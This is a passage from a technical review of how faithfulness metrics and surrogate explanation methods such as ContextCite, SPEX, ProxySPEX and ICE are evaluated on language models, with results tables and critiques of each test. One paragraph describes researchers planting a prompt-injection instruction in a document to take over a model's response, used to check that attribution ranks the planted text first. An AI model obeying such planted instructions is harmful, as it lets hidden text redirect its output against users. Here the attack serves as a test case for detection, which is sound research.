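Most of the shortfall comes from the intercept. The Shapley surrogate must predict 0 for the empty text, so its predictions are far too low for a typical mask, which keeps about half of the sentences. Changing only the intercept raises $R^2$ from −3.27 to 0. The rest of the shortfall comes from the scores. A least-squares fit to equally weighted masks can never have a negative $R^2$ on those masks, because setting every score to zero and predicting the mean would already give an $R^2$ of 0.

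Longer inputs probably make the mismatch worse. Almost all masks of a long text keep about half of its units, so the test, which weights all masks equally, hardly ever includes the two extremes that SHAP has to match, keeping every unit and keeping none.

Sampling error could also explain a negative $R^2$. KernelSHAP only estimates the Shapley values of a long text, and the errors add up when a prediction sums hundreds of scores. If each of 400 scores is off by about 0.02, the errors add roughly 0.04 to the mean squared error. If the standard deviation of the output is 0.2, this lowers $R^2$ by about 1.

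The different weighting alone can therefore produce a negative $R^2$, but other causes may have contributed in these experiments. Repeating the test with a refitted intercept, and then with more samples, would help separate the causes. Whatever the cause, the result is a good reason not to add up SHAP scores to predict the output for a half-empty text. It does not show that SHAP fails at its own task, which is to divide the difference between the outputs for the full and the empty input among the units. Butler and colleagues' comparison of ProxySPEX with the LASSO does not have this problem, because they fitted both to masks drawn uniformly at random.

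Manna and Sett propose a test that doesn't remove words. They look for a text that is very similar to the original but gets a different label from the model, for example after replacing a word with a near-synonym, misspelling it or changing a name. They reason that the model must have processed the two texts differently, so a faithful explainer should also explain them differently. They measure the difference between the two rankings of words as

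$$\text{distance} = \frac{1-\tau}{2},$$

where $\tau$ is a rank correlation. The distance is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for opposite ones. A larger distance counts as better.

They describe this as a necessary but not sufficient condition for faithfulness. Random scores would do fairly well, with an average distance of about 0.5. But the condition is not strictly necessary either. If a classifier adds up a score for each word, replacing one word can change the label while the scores of all the other words stay the same. The correct explanations of the two texts would then be almost identical, and so would score poorly on the test. The search for similar texts also brings back some of the old circularity, because one version uses the leave-one-out method to decide which words to replace first, removing each word and measuring the effect.

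### Testing the metrics

Researchers can check a metric by applying it to explanations whose relative quality they already know. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) did this in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*. They define the diagnosticity of a metric as the probability that it rates the more faithful of two explanations higher:

$$D = P\big(\text{metric rates } u \text{ above } v \;\big|\; u \text{ is more faithful than } v\big).$$

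To estimate diagnosticity, they take $u$ from a real explanation method and use random scores for $v$, assuming that the real explanation is usually more faithful. They found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency had higher diagnosticity than the other metrics they compared, and needed fewer model runs.

Zhao and Aletras later ran the same kind of test and got less favourable results. The normalised hard versions of both metrics rated the real explanation above random scores less than half of the time. Diagnosticity therefore seems to depend a good deal on how researchers implement a metric, including how they count ties. Telling real explanations from random scores is also a weak test, and a metric can pass it by resembling the methods that produced the real explanations.

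Zheng and colleagues used a stricter test for F-Fidelity. They added increasing amounts of random noise to an existing explainer's output to create a series of explainers that should get steadily worse. They then computed the Spearman correlation between this known order and each metric's ranking. In one version they first combined the scores for explanations of all sizes, and in the other they computed a correlation for each size and averaged the results. F-Fidelity consistently recovered the order better than earlier metrics in both versions, on images, time series and text.

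This test checks only whether a metric detects gradual differences caused by random noise. An explainer can also be systematically wrong, for instance by giving both "never" and "fails" a positive score, and a metric that reliably detects noise may still miss such an error. Also, if the original explainer was poor, adding noise may not make it less faithful.

Researchers can test explainers without assuming that any existing one is good by training a model to rely on words they have chosen. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added artificial words to a classifier's training texts so that these words determined the label. In the simplest case, the label depended on a single word. In harder cases, it depended on the presence of two words or on their order. After checking that the trained classifier relied on the shortcut, they tested whether explanation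 methods ranked the planted words highest.

Some of the most popular methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts. For BERT, scoring each word by the length of its gradient vector worked remarkably well, although others had dismissed this method as too simple. Bastings and colleagues used BERT and an older type of network, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for current language models. The same design can also test a faithfulness metric, which should score an explanation that ranks the planted words first above one that misses them.

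Planted shortcuts provide a correct answer that doesn't depend on how the model reacts to missing words, but they are usually much simpler than what a model learns from ordinary text. An explainer that finds one decisive word may still fail when the output depends on weak evidence from many sentences, and nobody knows the correct scores in that case.

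## How surrogate explanations of large language models have scored

Researchers who explain language models that write text have mostly used removal tests and surrogate fidelity, even though planted shortcuts give a known answer. The papers that introduced ContextCite, MExGen, SPEX and ProxySPEX each compare the new method with a few older ones on these measures. Two further studies try to avoid querying a large model hundreds or thousands of times per explanation. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) computes the explanation on a cheaper model, and *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network to produce it.

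| Study | Models explained | Units | Queries per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen-Wang and colleagues (ContextCite) | Llama-3-8B, Phi-3-mini | Sentences | 32 to 256 |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues (MExGen) | DistilBart (306 million parameters), Flan-T5-Large (770 million), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) | Sentences mixed with phrases or words | Ten per unit for C-LIME |
| Kang and colleagues (SPEX) | DistilBERT, Llama-3.2-3B | Words or sentences | 16,128 to 43,008 |
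| Butler and colleagues (ProxySPEX) | DistilBERT, CLIP, Llama models | Words, sentences or image patches | About 700 to 37,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and five others | Tokens, or whole examples in a prompt | 1,000, mostly to a cheap model |
| Rezaee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, GPT-4o mini | Sentences | None after training |

These models are old and mostly small by the standards of 2026. All came out in 2024 or earlier, and DistilBERT and DistilBart are older than ChatGPT. Most of those that generate text have 20 billion parameters or fewer. The main exceptions are GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, which has 685 billion. None is of the newer type that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

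### ContextCite against attention, gradients and leave-one-out

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. In TyDi QA, the model answers a question from a whole Wikipedia article; in HotpotQA, it has to combine facts from several documents; and in CNN DailyMail, it summarises a news article. They split each response into sentences, explained each sentence separately and averaged the results.

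The ContextCite paper compared its method with leave-one-out, attention weights averaged over the whole network, and the size of the gradient for each source sentence. A fourth baseline used a separate embedding model, rather than the model being explained, to measure how similar each source sentence is to the generated statement.

With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat all four baselines on both the top-$k$ drop (for $k$ = 1, 3 and 5) and the linear datamodeling score (LDS). More queries could improve its scores. No method can beat leave-one-out at $k=1$, but ContextCite matched it with considerably fewer queries than leave-one-out needs on a long article. The LDS comparison is less fair to the baselines, because its random test masks resemble the ones used to fit ContextCite.

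Attention weights scored close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Someone who had tested only the Llama model could have concluded that attention weights were a good substitute for ContextCite and needed much less computation.

In the same paper, the researchers tested ContextCite on a case where they knew the right answer beforehand. They planted an instruction in a document to take over the model's response, an attack known as prompt injection. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time, for both handwritten attacks and attacks optimised by an algorithm. This is good evidence that the method finds a dominant cause, but the test is easy because text that takes over the whole response should have a much larger effect than any other text.

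Cohen-Wang and colleagues also gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sentences and asked it to check its answer or to answer again. It did better at both than with the full context. The ranking therefore picks out useful sentences, but a good search engine might do that too without showing which sentences the model had originally used.

### MExGen against other perturbation methods

Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the area under a perturbation curve, which plots the change in output as they removed the highest-ranked parts of the input, up to 20% of the tokens. A larger area is better. Their main baseline was PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default method for text, which groups tokens into clusters and gives every token in a cluster the same score. PartitionSHAP explains one output token at a time, so they added up its scores over all output tokens.

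| Dataset and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

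Both C-LIME and L-SHAP beat PartitionSHAP in every row, but the margin is large only for DistilBart, the smallest model, where C-LIME's area is 37% to 39% larger than PartitionSHAP's. For the other two models, it is 3% to 6.5% larger. In the plots, C-LIME stays ahead for at least the first 10% of the tokens, then PartitionSHAP catches up and the curves cross. L-SHAP tied with C-LIME in one row and beat it in another, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that C-LIME consistently outperformed the other methods.

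Leave-one-out needs a tenth of C-LIME's queries, yet it scored only 2% to 4% lower for DistilBart and Flan-T5-Large. For Flan-UL2, it scored 11% to 14% below C-LIME and also below PartitionSHAP. Flan-UL2 returned only text, so the score had to be computed by comparing summaries, which misses changes in probability that leave the text the same. That may explain the wider gap, but Flan-UL2 is also much larger than the other models, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

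C-LIME did better than Captum's version of LIME, but the comparison covers only one small model, DistilBart, and one dataset, XSUM. Captum needs probabilities, which Flan-UL2 did not provide, and it did not support Flan-T5-Large. The comparison is better controlled than most in this field because both methods used the same units and scalarizer, so the difference must come from how each draws its masks and fits the surrogate.

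Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tested explanations with a different scalarizer from the one used to build them. Matching scalarizers generally gave the best result, but in some cases C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP even with a mismatched scalarizer. For example, C-LIME explanations based on BERTScore did better on a log-probability test than PartitionSHAP explanations based on log-probabilities. This is stronger evidence for C-LIME than the matched comparisons, because the mismatch put C-LIME at a disadvantage.

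The user study that favoured BERTScore over log-probability used DistilBart's summaries of ten XSUM articles. Significantly more participants also thought C-LIME explained the summary better than L-SHAP, even though both have an area of 14.7 for this model and dataset. Participants had no clear preference between scores for sentences and scores for a mix of sentences and phrases. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude from the preference for BERTScore that nothing may sometimes be lost by having only text output, but the study measured plausibility, so it can't support that conclusion.

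### What interactions add

Kang and colleagues measured $R^2$ on three tasks. DistilBERT, an encoder with about 66 million parameters, classified film reviews. Llama-3.2-3B answered questions from HotpotQA and from DROP, whose questions require counting, adding or sorting facts from a paragraph. The table shows some of their results. The linear column gives the better score from either LIME or a linear surrogate fitted to uniformly drawn masks.

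| Task | Length | Linear surrogate | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (DistilBERT) | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews (DistilBERT) | 128–255 words | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Film reviews (DistilBERT) | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA (Llama-3.2-3B) | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA (Llama-3.2-3B) | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| DROP (Llama-3.2-3B) | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.58 |
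| DROP (Llama-3.2-3B) | 256–511 words | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| DROP (Llama-3.2-3B) | 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | 0.55 |

SPEX beat the linear surrogates in every group, including those not shown here. Its gain on Llama, the model that generates text, was large for short inputs and much smaller for long ones. For DROP paragraphs of 256 to 511 words, SPEX needed at least 35,328 queries to raise $R^2$ from 0.44 to 0.48. It left between a third and a half of the variation in Llama's output unexplained, except on the shortest HotpotQA inputs. All the $R^2$ values close to 1 come from DistilBERT, which does not generate text.

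For short inputs, methods that list every combination up to a fixed size did about as well as SPEX, and sometimes better. On HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 31 sentences, a surrogate with all pairs and triples scored 0.72 and SPEX scored 0.67. SPEX's advantage is that it still runs when there are too many combinations to list.

ContextCite fits a linear surrogate to uniformly drawn masks, much like one of the baselines in SPEX's tests, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues report high LDS values on HotpotQA with at most 256 queries. Yet the linear surrogates in SPEX's tests had an $R^2$ of only 0.38 to 0.53 on that dataset with more than 16,000 queries. A shortage of queries can hardly explain the poor fit, so the linear form itself must miss much of the model's behavior. The results are compatible because LDS depends only on the order of the predicted outputs. The two teams also used different Llama models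 and explained different numerical outputs, and Kang and colleagues replaced removed sentences with a placeholder instead of deleting them. A linear surrogate can probably find the important sentences in such a task, but it is a poor guide to how much the output will change when they are removed.

In removal tests on inputs of 32 to 63 units, SPEX beat all other methods on HotpotQA and DROP, and on film reviews it scored about the same as methods that include all pairs. On longer inputs, where linear methods were the only feasible alternatives, it beat them on all three tasks. On HotpotQA, its top interactions also contained more of the sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answers than the top interactions of two other methods did, which is evidence of plausibility.

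A small follow-up to the trolley puzzle tested an explanation with a more natural edit, removing a whole sentence. Llama-3.2-3B answered the modified puzzle correctly in only 11.8% of 1,000 runs. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which is about the strain of pulling the lever without stretching first. When Kang and colleagues removed that sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%. In this one example, the explanation identified a real effect that a reader would not have guessed, because the sentence adds a reason not to pull the lever and should help the model reach the right answer.

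### Fewer queries with ProxySPEX

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and the LASSO on film reviews, HotpotQA, DROP and captioned images. On average, ProxySPEX's $R^2$ was roughly 15% to 25% higher than the LASSO's, and the gap grew as they added queries. The LASSO soon stopped improving, as one would expect if the rest of the variation came from interactions. In the removal test, removing the units ProxySPEX selected also changed the output more than removing those the LASSO selected.

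The claim that ProxySPEX needs a tenth of SPEX's queries is based on results from the two encoders, DistilBERT and CLIP. The time savings were smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP. ProxySPEX beat the LASSO on the two question-answering tasks, but the size of the models is unclear because the main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters and the appendix lists Llama-3.2-3B.

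SPEX itself did worse than the LASSO in three of the four removal tests because it had too few queries. For the DROP paragraphs, the limit was 16,384 to 36,864 queries, depending on length. Kang and colleagues had reported that SPEX often beats linear surrogates even when limited to a sixteenth of its usual number of queries. The two teams overlap, so a poor implementation is unlikely to explain the difference. The later study's longer inputs or stronger linear baseline may explain it.

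Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to parts of a model instead of parts of a text. They switched off random sets of attention heads, the components that move information between positions, in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B at a time. They fitted a surrogate to the model's accuracy on 120 history questions and used it to choose which of the 96 heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, the heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those chosen by the LASSO. This suggests that the interaction terms captured effects that carry over to new questions, but the test did not measure how well the terms describe a single answer.

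### Explaining an expensive model through a cheap one

With 1,000 queries per explanation, explaining 50 of GPT-4o's predictions costs upwards of $100, by the estimate of Liu and colleagues. They instead run LIME or KernelSHAP on a small Qwen or Llama model and use the result as an explanation of the large one. Different language models often respond similarly to similar inputs, so the scores may carry over. Two checks decide when to rely on this:

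1. Before using a cheap model on a task, they explain up to 50 inputs with both models, choosing only inputs on which the models agree. For each input they compute $d_i = q_{\text{proxy}}(x_i) - 0.9\,q_{\text{oracle}}(x_i)$, where $q_{\text{proxy}}$ and $q_{\text{oracle}}$ are the fidelities of the cheap and the expensive explanation to the expensive model. The cheap model passes if a 99% confidence interval for the average of $d_i$ lies above zero.
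2. For each new input, they check whether the two models give the same answer. If they do not, the method falls back on explaining the expensive model directly.

The tests used 2,210 sentences from film reviews (SST), 1,321 exam questions (MMLU) and 200 questions with short written answers (Natural Questions). Liu and colleagues report that the cheap explanations kept more than 90% of the fidelity at about 11% of the cost. The 90% figure is partly a result of the screening, which is designed to approve only models that keep at least that much. On average, 98.9% of the screening's approvals were correct, although for LIME it rejected a fifth to a quarter of the cheap models that were good enough.

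The saving depends on the task. With GPT-4o as the expensive model and LIME as the explainer, the best cheap model that ran locally saved 93% on film reviews, just over 90% on Natural Questions and 82% on exam questions. If running a model locally counts as free, the remaining 18% on exam questions went to explaining about 235 of the 1,321 questions with GPT-4o itself, for screening or because the models disagreed. Savings were much smaller when the expensive model cost less. For GPT-4o mini on exam questions, the average cheap model used through a paid service saved only 45%.

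Liu and colleagues expect the method to work less well on difficult reasoning tasks, such as complex symbolic logic. Small and large models agree less often on these tasks, so more inputs would go to the expensive large model. Agreement on the answer is also a rather weak check, since two models can give the same answer while relying on different words in the input.

Fidelity here means accuracy, the share of altered inputs for which the surrogate predicts the expensive model's output. Keeping 90% of the fidelity is therefore easier than it sounds. Suppose that 85% of the altered copies of a review keep their original label, and that an explanation computed on GPT-4o predicts 92% of the labels. A surrogate that always predicts the original label explains nothing, but it would be right for 85% of the copies, which is about 92% of the GPT-4o explanation's fidelity.

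Two applications give a better idea of how much information surrogate explanations preserve. In the first, Liu and colleagues removed the least important worked examples from a prompt until GPT-4o's performance fell to 90% of its original level. Averaged over eight tasks, surrogate explanations let them remove 91.7% as many examples as GPT-4o's own explanations did. But removing examples at random also works fairly well. On high-school chemistry questions, for instance, they could remove 29.0% of the examples at random, 41.0% using surrogate explanations and 49.2% using GPT-4o's own. On average, surrogate explanations achieved about two-thirds of the improvement over random removal that GPT-4o's own explanations did. They still did better than two existing methods for shortening prompts.

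In the second application, the researchers added harmful examples to a prompt until GPT-4o's accuracy on film reviews fell below 80%. They then removed every example with a negative score. Accuracy rose to 94.0% when the scores came from the cheap explanations and 94.2% when they came from GPT-4o's own, compared with 87.1% after random removal. As with ContextCite's planted instructions, the researchers knew which examples were harmful.

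These results seem hard to reconcile with the same team's later tests of Focus-LIME on contracts and scientific papers, where explanations computed entirely on a cheap model scored zero. The successful tests used short texts, or prompts divided into a modest number of examples. A cheap model may be a good substitute for ranking a few units but a poor one for finding a handful of words among thousands.

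### A trained network instead of queries

Rezaee and colleagues go further and make no queries to the model they are explaining once their explainer is trained. They first collect prompts and the model's responses, and use them to train an energy-based model, a network that returns a low number for a prompt and response that belong together and a high number for a mismatched pair. This network then guides the training of a second network, the interpreter, which selects the prompt sentences that best fit a chosen sentence of the response. The system has about 181 million parameters.

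This surrogate is global, like TREPAN, and is not fitted to altered copies of the input being explained. It learns mainly which prompts and responses go together. It could do this well by learning which sentences share a topic, whether or not the explained model used those sentences. Querying the model with shortened prompts during training can reduce that risk, but Rezaee and colleagues describe this step as optional for standard benchmarks.

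The energy-based model was tested on 500 sets of sentences written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with an output sentence, a prompt sentence that supports it and a distractor on the same topic. It ranked the supporting sentence above the distractor in 95.4% of sets. A version trained only to recognise the explained model's style did so in 57.2%, hardly better than chance. The energy-based model therefore does more than match topics, but the test measures logical support as judged by Gemini, not influence on the explained model.

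They also measured how often another explainer gave the interpreter's top sentence one of its two highest scores. For GPT-4o mini's answers to everyday, medical and legal questions, they asked five language models to score the prompt sentences. The interpreter agreed with these models in 64% to 75% of cases, and the models agreed with one another in 49% to 85%. That is a good result for such a small network, but it measures plausibility, since the five models were giving opinions about which sentences mattered.

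On a second task, a model had to write a short biography from a list of facts. The interpreter's top fact agreed with leave-one-out in 58% of cases and with a probability-based version of LIME in 47%. It agreed more often, in 71% of cases, with a simple program that looks for words shared by the fact and the output. Of these baselines, only leave-one-out and LIME query the model on altered prompts, so the figures give some reason to suspect that the interpreter relies on similarity of wording.

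In the same tables, Rezaee and colleagues report results for two versions of LIME, one that explains the probability of the target sentence and one that explains how much the generated text deteriorates. The text-based version's top fact was among the word-matching program's top facts 94% of the time, compared with 17% for the probability-based version. The two versions belong to the same family and use the same units, so most of the difference probably comes from the quantity each one explains.

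Tied scores may have inflated some of these agreement figures. In every case, the word-matching program's top fact was among the top facts of all six methods that use the model's internals or probabilities, yet some of those methods agreed with each other only 12% of the time.

### Findings that recur and findings that depend on the test

The most consistent finding is that explanations fitted to the model's outputs on altered inputs identify influential parts of the input better than attention or gradients do. This held for ContextCite on two models. Attention and leave-one-out can also agree very little. In Rezaee and colleagues' tables, attention rollout, which traces attention through successive layers, picked one of leave-one-out's top facts only 12% of the time.

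Including interactions also improves predictions wherever the explainer has enough queries, both on encoders and on models that generate text. The benefit is largest for short inputs. For long ones, it can take tens of thousands of queries to gain a few hundredths of $R^2$. ContextCite's 32 queries may be the better choice for finding which sentence an answer came from. Interactions are more worth the extra queries when the goal is to predict the effect of removing several sentences together.

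Several rankings depend on the test. Leave-one-out beats PartitionSHAP when the test uses log-probabilities but loses to it when the test compares summaries. C-LIME and L-SHAP tie on a perturbation curve, but people prefer C-LIME. Explanations from a cheap model score almost as well as the original model's on accuracy, but a third of their advantage disappears when the comparison includes random removal.

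The studies also cannot be combined into one ranking of methods. ContextCite, SPEX and ProxySPEX all used HotpotQA with sentences as units, but ContextCite's evaluation differs from the other two in its removal operator, output number and metrics. Apart from SPEX and ProxySPEX, none of the new methods appears as a baseline in another's evaluation. Each team tested its own method, usually with masks or a scalarizer similar to those it had used to build the explanation. An independent comparison on a current model, with the same units and number of queries for every method, would be more informative than another team's test of its own method.

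## Whether the scores can be trusted on large language models

The removal tests in these studies assume that when removing words changes the output, the size of the change measures how much the model relied on those words. This assumption was already doubtful for small classifiers, which can react to damaged text as well as to missing evidence. Large language models add further problems because they can answer from memory, refuse an odd request, or base a late sentence on something they wrote earlier instead of on the prompt.

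### One ranking under two removal operators

In ICE, a preprint of March 2026, Basu and Chakraborty examine whether the verdict on an explanation depends on how the test removes words. They keep the fifth of the tokens that the explanation ranks highest and measure how much of the original output survives:

$$\mathrm{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(x_r) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $s(x)$ is the output for the full text, $s(x_r)$ the output when only the chosen tokens $r$ remain, and $s(\varnothing)$ the output for an empty text. In their example, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the model returns 0.78 for the full text and 0.50 for an empty one. Deleting every token except "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so the retention score is 0.79.

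ICE then draws 50 random sets with the same number of tokens and applies the same operator to each. The win rate is the share of these sets that retain less of the output than the explanation's tokens, so a random ranking should have a win rate of about 50%. In the example, "gorgeous" and "seductive" have a win rate of 92% under deletion but 44% under infill with words from other texts.

Basu and Chakraborty applied this test to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using rankings from attention and from gradients. The table gives some of the win rates for attention. In e-SNLI the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. SST-2 consists of single sentences from film reviews, and IMDB of whole reviews.

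| Model and task | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (3B), e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek (7B), SST-2 | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2 (3B), IMDB | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1 (8B), IMDB | 52.5% | 75.3% |

For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, which method scores better also depends on the operator. Gradients have a win rate of about 83% under both deletion and infill, while attention's win rate is slightly higher than that under deletion and much lower under infill.

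Differences this large are rare. Across the 21 attention results on short texts, the median win rate was only 1.7 points higher under deletion than under infill. Positive and negative gaps can offset each other in that figure, but the median absolute gap was still only 2.4 points. On IMDB, infill gave the higher win rate for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly damaged text, while infill at least preserves its length.

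Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both operators and treating agreement between them as strong evidence. Agreement makes it less likely that a quirk of one operator caused the result. But both operators leave the same fifth of the original text and break up its sentences, so they can also agree because they share a fault. As a check, Basu and Chakraborty looked at four film reviews in which gradients ranked a word like "a" above the obvious adjectives, and the win rate was zero under both operators. Their examples of faithful explanations are less convincing, because no independent evidence shows that those explanations were right.

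### Explanations that lose to random words

Without a random baseline, a researcher can't tell whether a retention score of 0.4 is good. In ICE, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had a win rate below 50% under deletion, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call such explanations "anti-faithful" and warn that they mislead users.

That label is too strong for many of the 18. Half of them have win rates between 45% and 50%, and only two fall below 40%, the threshold for "anti-faithful" in one of the preprint's figures. The formula also counts ties as losses. In a text of five tokens, the explanation keeps one, and a random draw ties with it by picking the same token a fifth of the time, so a random ranking would win only about 40% of the comparisons.

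Ties may also explain why win rates fell when Basu and Chakraborty tried placeholders on GPT-2. On SST-2, using a token for unknown words instead of deletion lowered the win rate from 59.8% to 12.9% for attention and from 52.8% to 22.0% for gradients. If the model returns the same output whichever words remain, every comparison is a tie and the win rate is zero, even though the explanation is no worse than a random one.

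For three of the models, Basu and Chakraborty compared each explanation's win rate on e-SNLI with how much it overlapped the words people had marked as evidence. The correlations were all below 0.04 in absolute value. Each covered between 351 and 493 texts, enough to rule out a strong relationship but not a weak one of around 0.1. Agreement with people was therefore a poor substitute for a faithfulness test on this task.

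None of these results on large language models involve a surrogate. ICE includes LIME only in a separate test on BERT, a small encoder. LIME had the highest sufficiency score of four methods on SST-2, at 0.617 (higher is better in this test). On the longer IMDB reviews, it scored 0.182, compared with 0.519 for gradients.

For the same test, the preprint reports how often each method beat random words by a statistically significant margin, and most of the entries are 0%. With 100 random sets per text and the preprint's correction for multiple testing, at least 50 of 500 texts have to pass before any count as significant. A method's explanations could therefore beat every random set on 49 texts and still be reported as 0%.

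ICE's results are still relevant to surrogates, because the test uses only the list of top-ranked tokens, and the gap between operators comes from how the model reacts to two kinds of altered text. The score for a LIME ranking would have the same uncertainty, although the size of the gap could differ. Surrogates also tend to score better on tests that use their own removal operator, so a fair evaluation should include a different one.

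### How much text remains

The number of tokens a test keeps can also change which method scores higher. On German texts with GPT-2, Basu and Chakraborty found that gradients scored 54.5% and attention 47.2% when the test kept a tenth of the tokens. When it kept half, attention scored 66.6% and gradients 42.0%.

A removal test with a fixed cut-off at least keeps the same number of words for every method. The soft metrics do not, because they keep or blank each word at random with a probability set by its score. If $s_i$ is the score of word $i$ in a text of $m$ words, the expected share of words that the sufficiency test keeps is

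$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i.$$

A method can therefore raise its sufficiency score by giving every word a higher number. Huang and Chan measured this bias on film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Random scores kept 80 words on average, attention kept 17, and Value Zeroing, which blanks one token at a time inside the network, kept 8. On the original sufficiency metric, random scores ranked second of eight methods at 0.132, while attention (0.052) and Value Zeroing (0.032) ranked lowest.

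Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$ and chooses $\alpha$ separately for each explanation, so that the average equals a fixed retaining probability $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

Suppose one method gives three words the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. Both methods rank the words the same way, but the first keeps 60% of them on average and the second keeps 42%. At $\pi = 0.42$, the correction squares the first set of scores and leaves the second unchanged. The two sets are then identical and get the same grade. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

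After the correction, random scores fell from second place to last on the film reviews, while attention and Value Zeroing took the top two places. The original ranking had mostly reflected how many words each method kept.

The correction holds the amount of text constant but not how the scores are spread. If the first method halves its scores to 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15, the correction turns them into about 0.57, 0.43 and 0.26 at $\pi = 0.42$, whereas it turns the original scores into 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. The original and halved scores can therefore get different grades, although they differ only in scale.

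Huang and Chan did not test LIME or SHAP, and it isn't obvious how to apply the metric to them. Surrogate scores can be negative or greater than 1, so they would need rescaling first. A score of zero also stays zero when raised to any positive power. If a surrogate gives only five of 100 sentences a non-zero score, as ContextCite's LASSO easily could, the average retaining probability can't rise above 5%.

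Fixing $\pi$ did not produce a clear winner among the methods Huang and Chan tested. Their own gradient-based method had the best average comprehensiveness on all three models, but they had used the same metric to choose how many of the network's layers it draws on. Random scores had a higher average comprehensiveness than at least two established methods on each model. Most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods rank the top words badly.

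### Answers that do not depend on the input

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Huang and Chan report comprehensiveness areas between 1.6 and 2.4 for one model. Blanking the whole text would score 1, so partly blanked texts may disrupt the model more than empty ones. The scores may also be high because the model often gives much the same answer with no text. The change in output from blanking the whole text, which is the score's denominator, would then be tiny.

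In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, which reports no experiments, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that removal tests are unreliable for large language models, partly because a model can ignore the input text and answer from what it learned in training. For example, it may keep predicting a sentiment after every word that expresses one has been removed. The paper is about explanations that models write about themselves, but the objection applies to any removal test.

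Suppose a model gives the answer "Paris" a probability of 0.95 with a document about France and 0.94 with no document. Removing either the best or the worst sentence from the document will then barely lower the probability. ICE's retention score is unstable in this case because its denominator is only 0.01, so a change of 0.005 in the output shifts the score by 0.5. Basu and Chakraborty prefer the win rate partly for this reason, but a win rate based on such tiny differences is weak evidence of whether the explanation is faithful.

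Rezaee and colleagues encountered this problem when a model wrote biographies from lists of facts. They removed the facts each explainer had selected and tested whether the new text still implied the original sentence. They report that removing the facts had a limited effect for every explainer, and attribute this to what the model already knew.

ContextCite suggests a reply to the objection. Its scores measure how much the supplied documents affect a statement, so if no document affects it, the correct explanation gives every source a score near zero. Those scores then correctly reveal that the model relied on memory. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that if an explanation attributes an answer to certain words and the answer stays the same without them, that can count as evidence against the explanation.

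The reply is a better argument for the explanation than for the usual metrics. A metric that rewards large drops in the answer's probability gives its lowest score to an explanation that correctly assigns zero to every document, and averaging over many inputs mixes these cases with real failures. Running the model once without any documents helps to separate them. If the answer's probability hardly changes, the researcher can report that input in a separate group.

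Even when a score correctly shows no effect from removing the document, the model may have taken its answer from the document, because it could have answered from memory if the document had been missing. Changing the fact is more informative here than deleting it. If the document now names Lyon as the capital and the model answers "Lyon", the model can use the document, although it may treat a surprising claim differently from a familiar one.

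Refusals cause the opposite error. If a fragment makes the model refuse in 80% of runs, the probability of the original answer can't exceed 0.20, whatever evidence the fragment still contains. A removal test would record a large drop, which would raise the explanation's faithfulness score. Comparing with random removals of the same length helps if they trigger refusals equally often, which researchers can check by reporting the refusal rate for both.

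Herrewijnen and colleagues also note that language models can give different answers to the same input, and that a change as small as a missing comma can alter the answer. In the ICE results, attention's win rate ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% when Basu and Chakraborty changed the prompt but kept GPT-2 and the SST-2 task the same. Running the model repeatedly on the unaltered input would show how much of a drop is noise, and testing several versions of the prompt would show whether the result depends on the wording.

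### Influence that passes through earlier output

A test that holds the earlier part of a response fixed can miss an indirect effect. In ContextCite's example, the model can work out an age from the birth year it has just stated.

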